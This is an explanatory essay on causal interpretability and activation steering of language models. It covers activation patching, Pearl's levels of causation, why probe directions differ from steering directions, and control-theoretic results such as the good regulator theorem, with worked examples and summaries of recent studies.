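# Causal analysis of neural networks for steering them: why it is needed and how to do it at scale

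## What it means for one part of a network to cause an output

Causal analysis of a neural network is the study of how the network's output changes when someone changes a quantity inside it. Most of the work concerns large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which continue a text one small piece at a time. Engineers design the training procedure, but they do not decide what the model learns. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's predictions are good, so nobody writes the resulting computation directly. The field that examines this computation is called mechanistic interpretability. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) review the field and ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer.

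One practical use of such understanding is steering, which means changing a model's internal state while it runs to change its behaviour. For example, an operator might want the model to refuse a dangerous request without retraining it. To steer deliberately, the operator has to know what effects a given change will cause.

### From a prompt to the next word

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, use a prompt that is short enough to follow all the way through a model:

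> Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is

The right continuation is "blue". Most language models today are transformers, and a transformer gets from the prompt to a prediction as follows.

1. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The box prompt makes about fifteen.
2. The model looks up a starting vector for each token, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. At this stage the vector at "blue" carries nothing about boxes.
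3. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer begins with a set of attention heads. A head gives every position a set of weights over itself and the positions before it, mixes information from those positions in proportion to the weights, and adds the mixture to the position's own vector. Heads are the only means by which the word "blue" can affect what happens at the final "is".
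4. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a longer one, applies a nonlinear function, shrinks it back and adds the result.
5. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides by the total, which gives probabilities that add up to 1.

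The program draws a token from those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the procedure. A long answer takes hundreds of these rounds. Most methods for tracing a computation deal with one chosen token, and Barez and colleagues list behaviour that unfolds over many tokens as an unsolved problem.

The running vector at each position is the residual stream. No layer replaces it; every layer adds to it. Barez and colleagues write the update at layer ℓ as

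h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ)),

where h′(ℓ) is the stream after the heads have added their output and before the MLP has. (They leave out a rescaling step called layer normalisation.) If one applies the formula layer by layer, the stream at any depth turns out to be a plain sum: the starting vector plus everything that heads and MLPs have added so far. So one can point to the contribution of a single head and ask what the output would be without it. Subtracting that contribution at the end does not give the answer, because every later head and MLP computes its own output from the running sum. Take one term away early on, and later terms change as well.

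### Components, features and probes

An activation is the vector of numbers that the network computes at a given layer and token position for a given input. A component is a part of the network as built, such as an attention head, an MLP layer or a neuron (a single unit inside an MLP). Components have clear boundaries, which makes them convenient to experiment on, but they often don't correspond to single concepts. Many neurons are polysemantic, the term Barez and colleagues use for a neuron that responds strongly to several unrelated concepts. Changing such a neuron affects the behaviour associated with each concept.

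For this reason many researchers now work with features. A feature is a direction in the space of possible activations, or a subspace spanned by a few directions, that researchers treat as a single variable. For example, a model might have a direction for "green", and the activation at a given position could extend far along it or hardly at all. Definitions differ in how much they require. Barez and colleagues call a structure a feature of a concept only if it both predicts the concept and causally affects it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a feature as any subspace and treat its meaning as an open question. The looser definition suits causal work better, because it does not assume the result of the experiment.

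There are several ways to find a feature. The simplest is the mean difference, which is the average activation on texts with a concept minus the average on texts without it. Another is to train a probe, a classifier (usually linear) that detects the concept from activations. The weights of a linear probe also define a direction. A third is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which needs no labelled texts. It is a second network trained to express each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. To steer with a direction v, researchers usually replace the activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength.

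### Setting a value instead of watching it

An intervention sets an internal variable to a chosen value and lets the rest of the computation run. When a model runs normally on the box prompt, the prompt determines the activation at the word "blue" in each layer. An experimenter can pause the run at an intermediate layer, replace that activation with the one the model computes at the same position for "Box A is red. Box B is green. Box A's color is", and let the remaining layers run. If "red" becomes more probable than in the normal run, the swap caused the rise, because the experimenter changed nothing else. This kind of intervention, which copies an activation from one run into another, is called activation patching.

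The notation for interventions comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl; *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) traces it to his 1995 work. P(y | h) is the probability of output y among the runs in which the activation happens to be h. P(y | do(h = h̃)) is the probability of y when the experimenter sets the activation to h̃, whatever the prompt would have produced. An activation can predict the output without affecting it. Suppose that a head in an early layer copies the colour of Box A to the full stop after "blue", and that no later head takes anything from that position. Over thousands of box prompts, the activation at the full stop would predict the model's answer very well, but setting it to another value would not change the answer.

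Joshi and colleagues apply the do-operator to anything an experimenter can change, including the prompt, weights, activations and features. The operator also covers steering, although steering shifts a value instead of fixing it.

The effect of a change depends heavily on where it is made. Shafran and Geva took a mean-difference direction for "green" and calculated how much adding it at each position of the box prompt would raise the probability of "green" as the next word. The effect was 3.2 times as large at the word "green" as at the final position, even though the output is generally far more sensitive to changes at the final position. These are first-order effects, calculated from the slope of the output with respect to the activation, so they describe small changes best.

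### Three levels of question

Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) gives the rule that one can answer a question only with information from its own level or a higher one. Joshi and colleagues apply these levels to interpretability, using a model's refusals as their example. The levels look like this for the box prompt.

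| Level | A question about the box prompt | What a "yes" supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Over many such prompts, does the activation at the final position predict which colour the model names? | A classifier can read the colour from that activation. | Whether later layers make any use of it. |
| Intervention | If the activation at "blue" takes the value it has in the "red" prompt, does "red" become more probable? | This change, at this place, shifts the answer on the prompts tested. | Whether the colour also travels by other routes, and whether the result holds for other wordings. |
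| Counterfactual | On one run the model wrongly answered "green". Would it have answered "blue" if the activation at the final position had had a different, stated value? | On that run, the change would have corrected the answer. | What the same change would do on any other prompt. |

The gap between the first two levels comes from common causes. In Joshi and colleagues' example, an activation may predict refusal only because an earlier layer encodes another concept that affects both. An experiment can rule this out, but more data of the same kind cannot.

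An intervention can change a model's answer without showing that the model needs the activation that was changed. If patching the activation at "blue" turns the answer to "red", the patch was sufficient to change the answer, but another route might supply the colour if that activation were removed. Similarly, a vector that reliably pushes a model towards refusal doesn't prove that the model has a matching refusal variable. Joshi and colleagues call such a vector a control handle, and treat the claim that the model has a matching variable as a separate one. The literature often blurs this distinction. In their pilot audit, about half the published claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supports. A control handle may be enough for someone who only wants to steer the model, provided it also works on the prompts that matter.

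Pearl's method for the counterfactual level has three steps: inferring the background conditions of a particular run from what happened (abduction), making the change (action), and working out the result with those conditions held fixed (prediction). According to Joshi and colleagues, ordinary activation patching performs only the second step, and most counterfactual claims about networks are really interventional.

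This seems too strict for the simplest case. If the variable is a raw activation and the outcome is the list of next-token probabilities, the prompt and the weights fix everything, so there are no hidden background conditions to infer. Running the same prompt again with the altered activation therefore answers the counterfactual question. Joshi and colleagues themselves say it is an open research question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers.

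Sampling does introduce hidden conditions, because the text a model writes also depends on random draws. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) treats each draw as a fixed rule applied to random noise. The rule adds a random number to every logit and takes the token with the largest total. The method infers noise that could have produced the observed sentence and reuses it after the intervention. Otherwise, the second sentence may differ from the first only because the random draws were different. The stricter view also holds for variables that are not explicitly labelled in the network, such as "the colour assigned to Box A". What it means to change only that variable depends on how one maps it onto activations, a problem that the theory of causal abstraction addresses.

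### Networks, patients and economies

A doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same time. Records of past treatment are misleading because sicker patients tend to receive more of the drug, so medical researchers rely on trials that assign treatment at random and compare averages. Economists are often worse off because they ask interventional questions, such as "what happens if we double the price?", but mostly have data on prices that sellers chose for their own reasons.

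Anyone who has a network's weights can read every internal variable, set it to any value, and repeat a run exactly, apart from small rounding differences between machines. They can run the same prompt with and without a change, so each prompt serves as its own control. Setting a variable also removes confounding by a common cause, because the experimenter's choice replaces whatever normally determines that variable. David Bau, who studies neural networks at Northeastern University, compares this with studying brains in Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*. He says neuroscientists may need five years to look at a handful of neurons, whereas a few minutes are enough to look at billions of signals in an artificial network, where the difficulty is sifting through them.

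A hypothetical model with 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and one MLP, has 32 × 33 = 1,056 components. At an assumed rate of a hundred runs a second, an experimenter could intervene on each component, for one prompt, in about eleven seconds. If each layer is given an SAE with 65,536 features, the model has about 2.1 million features, and intervening on each one takes nearly six hours. There are 65,536 × 65,536 × 31, or about 1.3 × 10¹¹, possible links between features in adjacent layers, and testing them one by one would take 42 years. Links can also skip layers, because the residual stream carries each layer's output to all the later ones, and including those makes the total sixteen times as large. Only a small share of SAE features is active on any one prompt, which shortens the work considerably. But a claim about the model's general behaviour needs many prompts, and parts may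 act together in ways that changing them one at a time does not reveal, which adds 557,040 possible tests for pairs of components alone.

There is also no list of the right variables for a network, whereas medicine can start from doses and blood pressure, and economics from prices and wages. The quantity that decides between "blue" and "green" may be spread over many heads and neurons, and Barez and colleagues stress that a model's concepts need not match any that people have words for. SAEs do not solve this problem because, as Joshi and colleagues point out, several different dictionaries can satisfy the training objective about equally well. A good fit therefore does not prove that the network uses a given feature as a unit. Similarly, finding one direction that steers refusal does not rule out others.

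The freedom to set any value also creates a problem, because the chosen vector may be one that no prompt would ever produce. The later layers then receive an input unlike any they received in training, and the output may change a great deal for reasons that have little to do with how the model normally produces a colour. Joshi and colleagues warn that a measured effect can reflect where a patch came from, how it was inserted or how strong it was. In Shafran and Geva's experiments, text became less fluent as the steering strength rose. An activation taken from a real "red" prompt is safer than an invented vector, but the other positions still hold what the model computed for the "blue" prompt, and the model may never produce that combination by itself.

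## Why a signal that predicts a behaviour may not control it

A probe can read a concept from an activation almost perfectly, yet steering along the probe's direction may barely change what the model does. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the information an activation encodes from the information the model uses, by removing a property from the activation and checking whether the behaviour changes. In the box prompt, removing the unused copy of the colour at the full stop would not change the behaviour.

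A signal can predict a behaviour without controlling it even when later layers use the activation, because a probe and those layers can combine the activation's numbers in different ways. Two numbers are enough to show this.

### An example with two numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that an activation consists of two numbers, h₁ and h₂, which a model computes while it reads a review. Half the reviews are positive. On average h₁ is higher by 1 for positive reviews, while h₂ has the same average for both kinds, so the mean difference is Δμ = (1, 0). Within each class both numbers are normally distributed with variance 1, and they rise and fall together with a correlation of 0.9. The within-class covariance matrix is therefore

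Σ = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]].

The later layers add the two numbers. The larger h₁ + h₂ is, the more positive the model's summary of the review.

Taken alone, h₂ is useless for telling the classes apart. It becomes useful next to h₁, because it shows how much of h₁ comes from the fluctuation that the two numbers share. If both are high, a shared fluctuation is the likely explanation. If h₁ is high and h₂ is ordinary, the review is probably positive. The best linear probe therefore subtracts most of h₂ from h₁. Its weights, known as the Fisher discriminant, are the mean difference multiplied by the inverse of the covariance matrix:

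w = Σ⁻¹Δμ = (1 / 0.19) × (1, −0.9).

Only the ratio of the probe's weights matters, so we can write its score as h₁ − 0.9h₂. This score is 1 higher on average for positive reviews. Its variance within each class is 1 − 2(0.9)(0.9) + 0.9² = 0.19, so its standard deviation is 0.436.

The usual measure of a probe is its AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If the two classes are normally distributed with equal covariance, the AUROC is Φ(δ / (σ√2)), where δ is the gap between their average scores, σ is the standard deviation of the scores within a class and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Here the AUROC is Φ(1.62), or about 0.95.

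A step of length 1 in the probe's direction raises h₁ by 0.743 and lowers h₂ by 0.669. The later layers add the two, so the output rises by only 0.07. The subtraction that makes the probe accurate also makes its direction a poor choice for changing the output. The same formulas give the figures for other directions.

| Direction | Variance of the score within a class | AUROC | Change in output per unit step |
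|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.9), the best probe | 0.19 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| (1, 0), the mean difference | 1 | 0.76 | 1 |
| (1, 1), the direction the later layers respond to | 3.8 | 0.64 | 1.41 |
| (0, 1), h₂ alone | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |

In the last row, the most extreme case, h₂ alone cannot classify a review, but raising it changes the output as much as the mean difference does.

A probe's weights are a rule for measuring the concept, while the mean difference is the change in the activation that goes with it. Multiplying the weights by the covariance gives the direction of the mean difference: Σ(1, −0.9) = (0.19, 0), which points along (1, 0). Haufe and colleagues set out this relation for brain imaging in 2014. A change of units affects steps and weights in opposite ways. If someone records h₂ on a scale that makes its numbers ten times as large, the step (1, 1) becomes (1, 10), but the probe's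 weights become (1, −0.09).

No number of labelled reviews is enough to identify the direction (1, 1), because the probe and the mean difference are computed from the labelled activations alone, without using the later layers. A second model could have the same activations on the same reviews but later layers that compute h₁ − h₂. Every average, covariance and probe would be the same, but a unit step along the probe's direction would now move the output by 1.41, and a step along (1, 1) would do nothing. The mean difference happens to work equally well in both models, but it would have no effect in a third model whose later layers use only h₂.

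Recording each output next to its activation would distinguish the two models here. A regression of the output on h₁ and h₂ would give the coefficients (1, 1) for the first model and (1, −1) for the second. This works because the recorded activations vary in both dimensions.

### When recorded outputs are not enough either

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that when the activations do not vary in the direction of the edit, even recorded outputs leave its effect open. They write H for the activation, F(H) for an output such as the log-probability of the correct answer, and Δ(H) for the change that an intervention makes. The quantity they want is the first-order effect of that change,

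α(Δ) = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)],

which multiplies the edit by the slope of the output and averages over prompts. They call it the intervention attribution. On the other side they put every statistic that someone could compute from activations and outputs recorded in normal runs, including correlations, mean differences and probe weights. The result says that two models can agree on all of these statistics and still differ in α.

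Apart from technical conditions that keep the averages finite, the proof makes three assumptions:

- The output is a smooth function of the activation, and the probe's target is that output, up to rescaling and random noise.
- The class of functions that the later layers might compute is broad. If it contains F, it also contains F plus any linear function.
- The average edit points at least partly outside the span of the differences between observed activations.

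An example with two prompts shows how the proof works. Suppose their activations (h₁, h₂) are (0, 0) and (1, 0), and their outputs are 0 and 1. The function F = h₁ fits both prompts, and so does F = h₁ + t·h₂ for any number t, because h₂ is zero on both. Raising h₂ by 1 then changes the output by t, which could be 5, −5 or 0.

The general proof does the same in many dimensions. Let x₁ be one observed activation and ζ a vector perpendicular to every difference between observed activations. Adding the term ζ · (x − x₁) to F leaves all the recorded outputs unchanged, along with every statistic computed from them, because the term is zero at every observed activation. But it changes the slope of F by ζ everywhere. If ζ points along the part of the edit that lies outside the observed span, scaling ζ can give the edit's effect any value, positive or negative.

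How much this limit matters in practice depends on the data. In Guo and colleagues' evaluation, each group of prompts with the same task, answer and length held at most eleven prompts. The differences between eleven activations span at most ten of an activation's thousands of dimensions, and more than 99.9% of the typical steering edit's length lay outside that span. Activations from a large and varied set of prompts could span the whole space, so the theorem would no longer apply, but regression would still estimate the response badly in directions where the activations hardly vary.

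The second assumption also treats the later layers as unknown. Anyone who has the weights knows these layers and can get the slope for a prompt directly from one backward pass, the procedure that training uses to work out how the output depends on each internal number. This takes little compute, so the theorem limits people who only have recordings and can't run the model.

### Predicted and realised effects

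Guo and colleagues tested the difference between predicting and controlling an output on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, all from 2024 or earlier, with one SAE for each model. The eleven tasks included naming capitals, completing antonyms and doing sums. They fitted a simple probe for each SAE feature, regressing the log-probability of the correct answer on the feature's score at the final token. The regression coefficient predicts how much the output should change per unit of steering. They compared this coefficient with the feature's attribution, and compared both with the actual effect of steering.

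For features chosen for their large coefficients, the actual effect of a small steering step was typically between 0.25% and 0.76% of what the probe predicted. This selection favours overestimates, so these ratios are probably unusually low. For features from a separate importance test, the attribution was typically 3% to 5% of the coefficient, which is still a large gap.

For small steps, the attribution matched the actual effect almost exactly, with a median ratio between 1.000 and 1.001. This is a weak test, because the attribution is by definition the slope for small steps. Larger steps are a stronger test. When the step was as large as the feature's highest observed activation, the attribution still had the right sign for nearly all features. At five times that size, its error was more than half of the actual effect in most cases.

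They also ablated single features by setting them to zero. When this changed the output, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases and the probe in 17–35%. The probe did worse than random guessing partly because a prediction of zero counted as wrong and the probe uses only the final token. For about a third of the features from the importance test in GPT-2 and the Gemma models, the probe predicted almost no change although the attribution was not negligible. Almost none of those features fired at the final token.

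Guo and colleagues trace the gap to three sources, and give a small example of each.

1. The output may be curved. If an activation is always −1 or 1 and the output is its cube, a line through the data has slope 1, but the true slope at both points is 3.
2. The probe may get credit for something else that varies along with what it reads. If two numbers are always equal and the output depends only on the second, a probe on the first finds a slope of 1, and editing the first does nothing.
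3. The size of the edit may vary with the model's sensitivity. Ablating a feature removes a lot where the feature is strong and nothing where it is absent, so multiplying the average edit by the average slope gives the wrong answer.

In the steering experiments, the edit had a fixed size, so only curvature and covarying activations contributed. Each contribution was typically 40% to 92% as large as the probe coefficient.

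The example for varying edits also shows that gradients can mispredict the effect of an edit. The activation is 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the output is its square divided by four. Setting the activation to zero lowers the output by 0.5 on average. The probe predicts this drop correctly, while the gradient predicts a drop of 1. Gradients did far better than probes on the real models, but their predictions are also estimates, and only running the intervention shows its actual effect.

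The choice of method changes which features someone would use. In 28 comparisons, the attribution ranked the feature with the largest steering effect first 16 times, the importance test 3 times and the probe coefficient once. In an example that Guo and colleagues selected after seeing the overall results, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that the importance test ranked first hardly changed this probability, while ablating the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

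### Between the probe and the mean difference

These comparisons concern features that someone found first and then ranked. Many steering methods instead compute a single direction from labelled texts, and the two-number example suggests that the mean difference will often steer better than the probe. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this along a continuous path from one to the other:

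w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the formula corrects for the covariance and gives a probe. As λ grows, the correction fades and the direction approaches the mean difference. In the two-number example the path runs through (1 + λ, −0.9). At λ = 1 the AUROC has fallen from 0.95 to 0.87, and the output moves by 0.50 per unit step. The path never reaches (1, 1), since the second number stays negative until it vanishes, so a search along it can miss the best steering direction altogether.

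The table above compared directions by a step of length 1, which is not quite fair, because step lengths depend on the units and one direction may do better only because it disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared directions at a fixed side effect. They measured how much each edit changed the model's next-token probabilities after 200 neutral sentences, using the KL divergence, which is zero if nothing changes. They then compared the steering effect of each direction at the strength that produced the same small divergence. Because this check covers only neutral text, two directions with equal side effects there could still disrupt the task itself to different degrees.

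The experiment covered two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the increase in the model's preference for a true answer over the best false one. For sentiment, the prompt was the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the steering effect was the shift towards words like "great" as the continuation.

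In all six combinations, the best probe lay near the point where λ equals the average variance per dimension. Its AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. The best steering directions lay much further along the path, with λ between 10 and 316 times that variance. On truthfulness, steering with the best probe's direction had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model. In 59 of 60 cases, the best steering directions lay closer to the mean difference than the best probes did, although the steering and probing regions overlapped in four of the 59. The exception was an early layer of Llama where the mean difference did not improve truthfulness.

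A simple calculation accounts for much of this. Suppose that the output responds only to the part of a push that lies along the mean difference. A direction's effect should then depend on its cosine with the mean difference (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) and on how hard one can push before reaching the permitted side effect. At the probe end, the cosine was 0.25 to 0.46, and the limit allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard, too little to make up for the lower cosine. The calculation correctly predicted the best steering region in all six combinations. The later layers of these models therefore seem to respond roughly along the mean difference. This is a finding about these concepts and doesn't follow from the definition of the mean difference. It is consistent with the mean difference's good results on AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods.

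It is much less certain whether a direction between the two ends steers better than the mean difference. In the first sentiment test, an intermediate direction, chosen on one part of the held-out data and tested on another, steered 27% to 56% more strongly. But the probe had been given the first 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 and the closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions from the steering prompts themselves, the gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell from 56% to 31% in Qwen. For truthfulness, the gain appeared at some layers and not at others. Anyone who wants to use an intermediate direction would have to test it on the layer and prompts they plan to use.

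### Moving directions to another model

The distinction between weights and displacements matters when transferring a direction from one model to another, just as it does when changing units. The two models' activations have different dimensions and no common axes, so Sadeghi and Becker used neutral text to fit a linear map from each model's activations to the other's. A steering direction is a displacement, so the map from the old model to the new one applies to it directly. A probe is a rule for measuring the old model's activations, so transferring it requires the reverse map, which converts the new model's activations into the old model's space. The transferred weights are the transpose of that reverse map times the original weights.

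In all twelve combinations of model pair and concept, probes transferred from one model to another kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the new model's own probes. Transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect of the new model's own mean differences, and in eleven of the twelve combinations they kept a smaller share than the probes did. This suggests that the way to read a concept is more similar across models than the way to change it.

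However, the evidence for this is weak. Nine of the twelve combinations were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker set in advance. The twelve share three models, so they are not independent tests. Probes so close to a perfect score also have little room to look worse, and on a scale that corrects for this, the count drops from eleven to nine. The maps also fitted the concept texts less well than the neutral ones, so the maps may account for some of the lost steering effect.

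### When the mean difference points the wrong way

The mean difference does not always steer in the intended direction. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) studied how a small model, Gemma 2 2B, handles questions about things that do not exist, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" The model made up answers to about 70% of these questions. Yet from the fifth layer on, a probe perfectly separated 50 such questions from 50 about real things (AUROC 1.000). The probe might have picked up on the odd spelling of invented names, but Galeone and colleagues point out that an attention head in the same model also separated obscure real things from famous ones (AUROC 0.993).

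They then looked for a direction that would make the model refuse. A model's output layer stores one vector per token, and pushing the activation along that vector makes the token more likely. They averaged the vectors of words that begin a refusal ("No", "cannot", "doesn't", "I") and subtracted the average for words that begin an answer ("The", "Yes", "is", "It"). They compared this intervention direction with two directions that detect fake questions. The first, also built from the output layer, contrasted cautious opening words with confident ones and had a cosine of 0.12 with the intervention direction. The second was the mean difference between activations on fake and real questions, and its cosine was −0.06. Two random directions in a space of this size would typically have a cosine of about ±0.02.

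Galeone and colleagues describe the cosine of 0.12 as a weak but real alignment, because it lay between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models. A simpler explanation is that the word lists overlap. Both contrasts count "I" as cautious and "The" as confident, though they put "It" on opposite sides. If the token vectors were equally long and otherwise unrelated, this overlap alone would produce a cosine of 0.11. The figure supports the claim that the two directions are far from identical, but it may reveal little about how the models work.

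Steering by adding the mean difference made the model refuse less often and invent more answers, the opposite of the goal. Amplifying an SAE feature that fired on 88% of the fake questions and none of the real ones did not change refusals, even at fifty times its normal strength. Steering with the detection direction built from cautious words cut invented answers from about 70% to about 40% without causing refusals on real questions.

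For the study's best-known results, Galeone and colleagues rotated the detection direction by 15 degrees towards the intervention direction and tested it on harder questions. Refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible inventions such as "Who signed the Treaty of Valmora?", with one wrong refusal among 55 real questions. This shows that the model can be steered towards refusing, but not that the rotation was responsible, because they report no result for the unrotated direction on the same questions. In an earlier trial with 20 fake questions, the unrotated direction led to refusals on 85%, the rotated one on 90% and the part of the intervention direction perpendicular to detection on 80%. With so few questions these differences are within chance, so the trial doesn't support the expectation that the intervention direction would steer the model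 better than the detection direction.

The angle between the direction that detects a behaviour and the direction that controls it is also a poor guide to whether the behaviour can be steered. Galeone and colleagues tested this on the model's tendency to wrap JSON output in code fences. A single direction from the output layer both detected the behaviour and removed it completely. However, a direction computed from activations with and without the fences was nearly perpendicular to it, as in the case of fake questions. Many directions can detect the same behaviour, so the angle depends on which one researchers choose.

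One likely reason the mean difference backfired here but worked for Sadeghi and Becker is that the two studies labelled different things. Galeone and colleagues labelled questions as fake or real, whatever the model did with them, and the resulting direction seemed to pick up differences in how the prompts were built. Sadeghi and Becker also tried to make their models say when they didn't know an answer, but they took their labels from the models' own answers to questions about films, books and places. The model already said that it didn't know on between 68% and 92% of the questions in their "unknown" class, so their mean difference came close to separating abstaining from answering. Adding it raised abstentions by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where the model had been giving varying wrong answers, but by at most 5 points where it kept repeating the same wrong answer. The two studies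 used different models and questions, so this explanation remains a guess until someone computes both kinds of mean difference in one model and steers with each.

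## When control needs a causal account and when trial and error is enough

Operators routinely change what a model does by rewriting the prompt or training on examples, and neither requires looking at the model's activations. This seems to contradict the idea that control requires causal knowledge, but whether it does depends on how much causal knowledge is meant.

1. To steer deliberately is to choose one intervention over others because of the effect one expects it to have on the output.
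2. Recordings of normal runs do not, in general, determine that effect.
3. So reliable steering requires knowing the effects of the available interventions, either from trying them or from calculating them with the weights.
4. A model in use receives prompts that differ from the ones its operator tested.
5. Whether an effect carries over to new prompts depends on the route by which the intervention changes the output.
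6. So reliable steering in use requires knowing the route.
7. Any part of the network could alter the route on some prompt.
8. So reliable steering requires knowing the whole mechanism.

Steps 3, 6 and 8 make increasingly strong claims, which require effect knowledge, route knowledge and mechanism knowledge, respectively. Knowing that adding a "green" direction to the box prompt raises the probability of "green" is effect knowledge. Route knowledge is knowing how the direction does this. It might change the colour that later layers assign to Box A, or it might make the word "green" more likely everywhere. Knowing which is true makes it possible to predict the effect on a question like "Is Box A the same colour as grass?", because only a change in the assigned colour would turn the answer to "yes". Mechanism knowledge would cover every part of the network that can affect the answer.

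Step 3 is hard to deny, because trial and error is one way to gain causal knowledge. Someone who tests ten steering strengths and keeps the best one has run ten interventions, and rewriting a prompt is an intervention too. Step 6 is open to dispute, because an operator who can test new prompts doesn't need to know the causal route, even if that route determines whether an effect carries over to them. Step 8 is weaker still, because a part that could matter on some prompt may rarely matter in practice.

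### What the good regulator theorem proves

The slogan "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system" seems to settle the matter in favour of the stronger claims. It comes from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and communication. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a system whose state S varies with fixed frequencies, a regulator that gives a response R, and an outcome Z that depends on both. They call regulation successful when the outcome has the lowest possible entropy,

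H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

which is zero if the outcome is always the same and grows as outcomes become more varied. They then prove that the simplest regulator with minimal entropy gives one fixed response to each state. In other words, R = h(S) for some function h.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that a regulator minimizes the entropy of outcomes but sometimes gives two different responses to the same state, and that these lead to different outcomes. Shifting a little probability from the response with the rarer outcome to the response with the more common one would make the outcome frequencies more unequal and lower the entropy, so it wasn't minimal. All the regulator's responses to a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. Keeping only one response for each state gives a function from states to responses.

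In the theorem, "model" means only this function, which can be trivial. For example, an operator could add a refusal vector to every prompt, so strongly that the network refuses everything. If the outcome is whether the network refuses or answers, it never varies, so its entropy is zero and the operator is an optimal regulator. But the steering is useless, and because h is constant, the rule contains no information about the network or the requests.

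The theorem also covers only the simplest optimal regulators. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that others may succeed equally well without being models, and call these "unnecessarily complex". *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the 1970 paper does not prove the claim in its title. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues prove a different version. If an agent keeps a system within a set of good states, an observer can interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. This holds very generally, but the beliefs may again be trivial, and they depend on how the observer interprets the agent.

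Neither result implies that an operator should study the network before trying to control it. Conant and Ashby say that a model may simply develop as someone improves the regulator, which fairly describes trial and error.

### What an agent must know to cope with change

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) reaches a much stronger conclusion by considering agents that perform well in many changed environments. The agent observes part of its environment, makes one decision and receives a payoff that depends on the environment and the decision. The environment is a causal Bayesian network, which consists of a graph showing how variables affect each other and the probabilities of each variable's values given its direct causes.

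The environment then shifts. A shift might fix a variable at some value, add a constant to it, swap yes for no, or mix such changes at random. The agent knows which shift has occurred but cannot practise in the new environment. Its regret δ is the gap between its expected payoff and the best possible expected payoff.

If the agent is optimal under every such shift, its decisions determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables upstream of the payoff. If its regret is at most δ, they determine an approximate version that may omit weak causal links. The errors in this version grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. The result assumes that the best decision depends on the environment, and it excludes a negligible set of finely tuned cases. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

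An invented example shows how decisions can reveal a causal model. An operator has to decide whether to block a drafted answer without seeing it. Blocking a harmful draft earns 1, blocking a harmless one costs 1, and letting a draft through earns 0. Let p be the probability that the draft is harmful when an experimenter switches on a certain feature. Now consider a mixture in which the experimenter forces the draft to be harmless with probability q and otherwise switches the feature on. The expected payoff from blocking is

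(1 − q)(2p − 1) − q,

which falls to zero at q = (2p − 1) / 2p. An optimal operator stops blocking at exactly this point. If the operator stops at q = 0.375, then p must be 0.8. The decisions have revealed the result of an intervention, whether or not the operator ever thought about probabilities. The full proof finds enough of these switching points to recover every parameter.

"Learning a causal model" therefore means here that anyone who could query the agent's decisions under all these shifts could work out the model from them. The agent might not store the model as a graph, and it need not have started with one.

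The original theorem applies only when the decision does not affect the environment, so it does not cover steering, which changes the network's computation. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions do affect their environment.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a related result for agents that do well on average, but not necessarily on every task. The tasks are bets on whether an action, repeated n times from the same state, will lead to a given next state more than k times. An observer can estimate the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's bets. The average error is bounded by a term that shrinks like 1/√n and another proportional to the agent's average regret. When n = 1, an agent can do well without an accurate model. Nayebi also points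 out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its tasks never test.

### When the agent is the person steering

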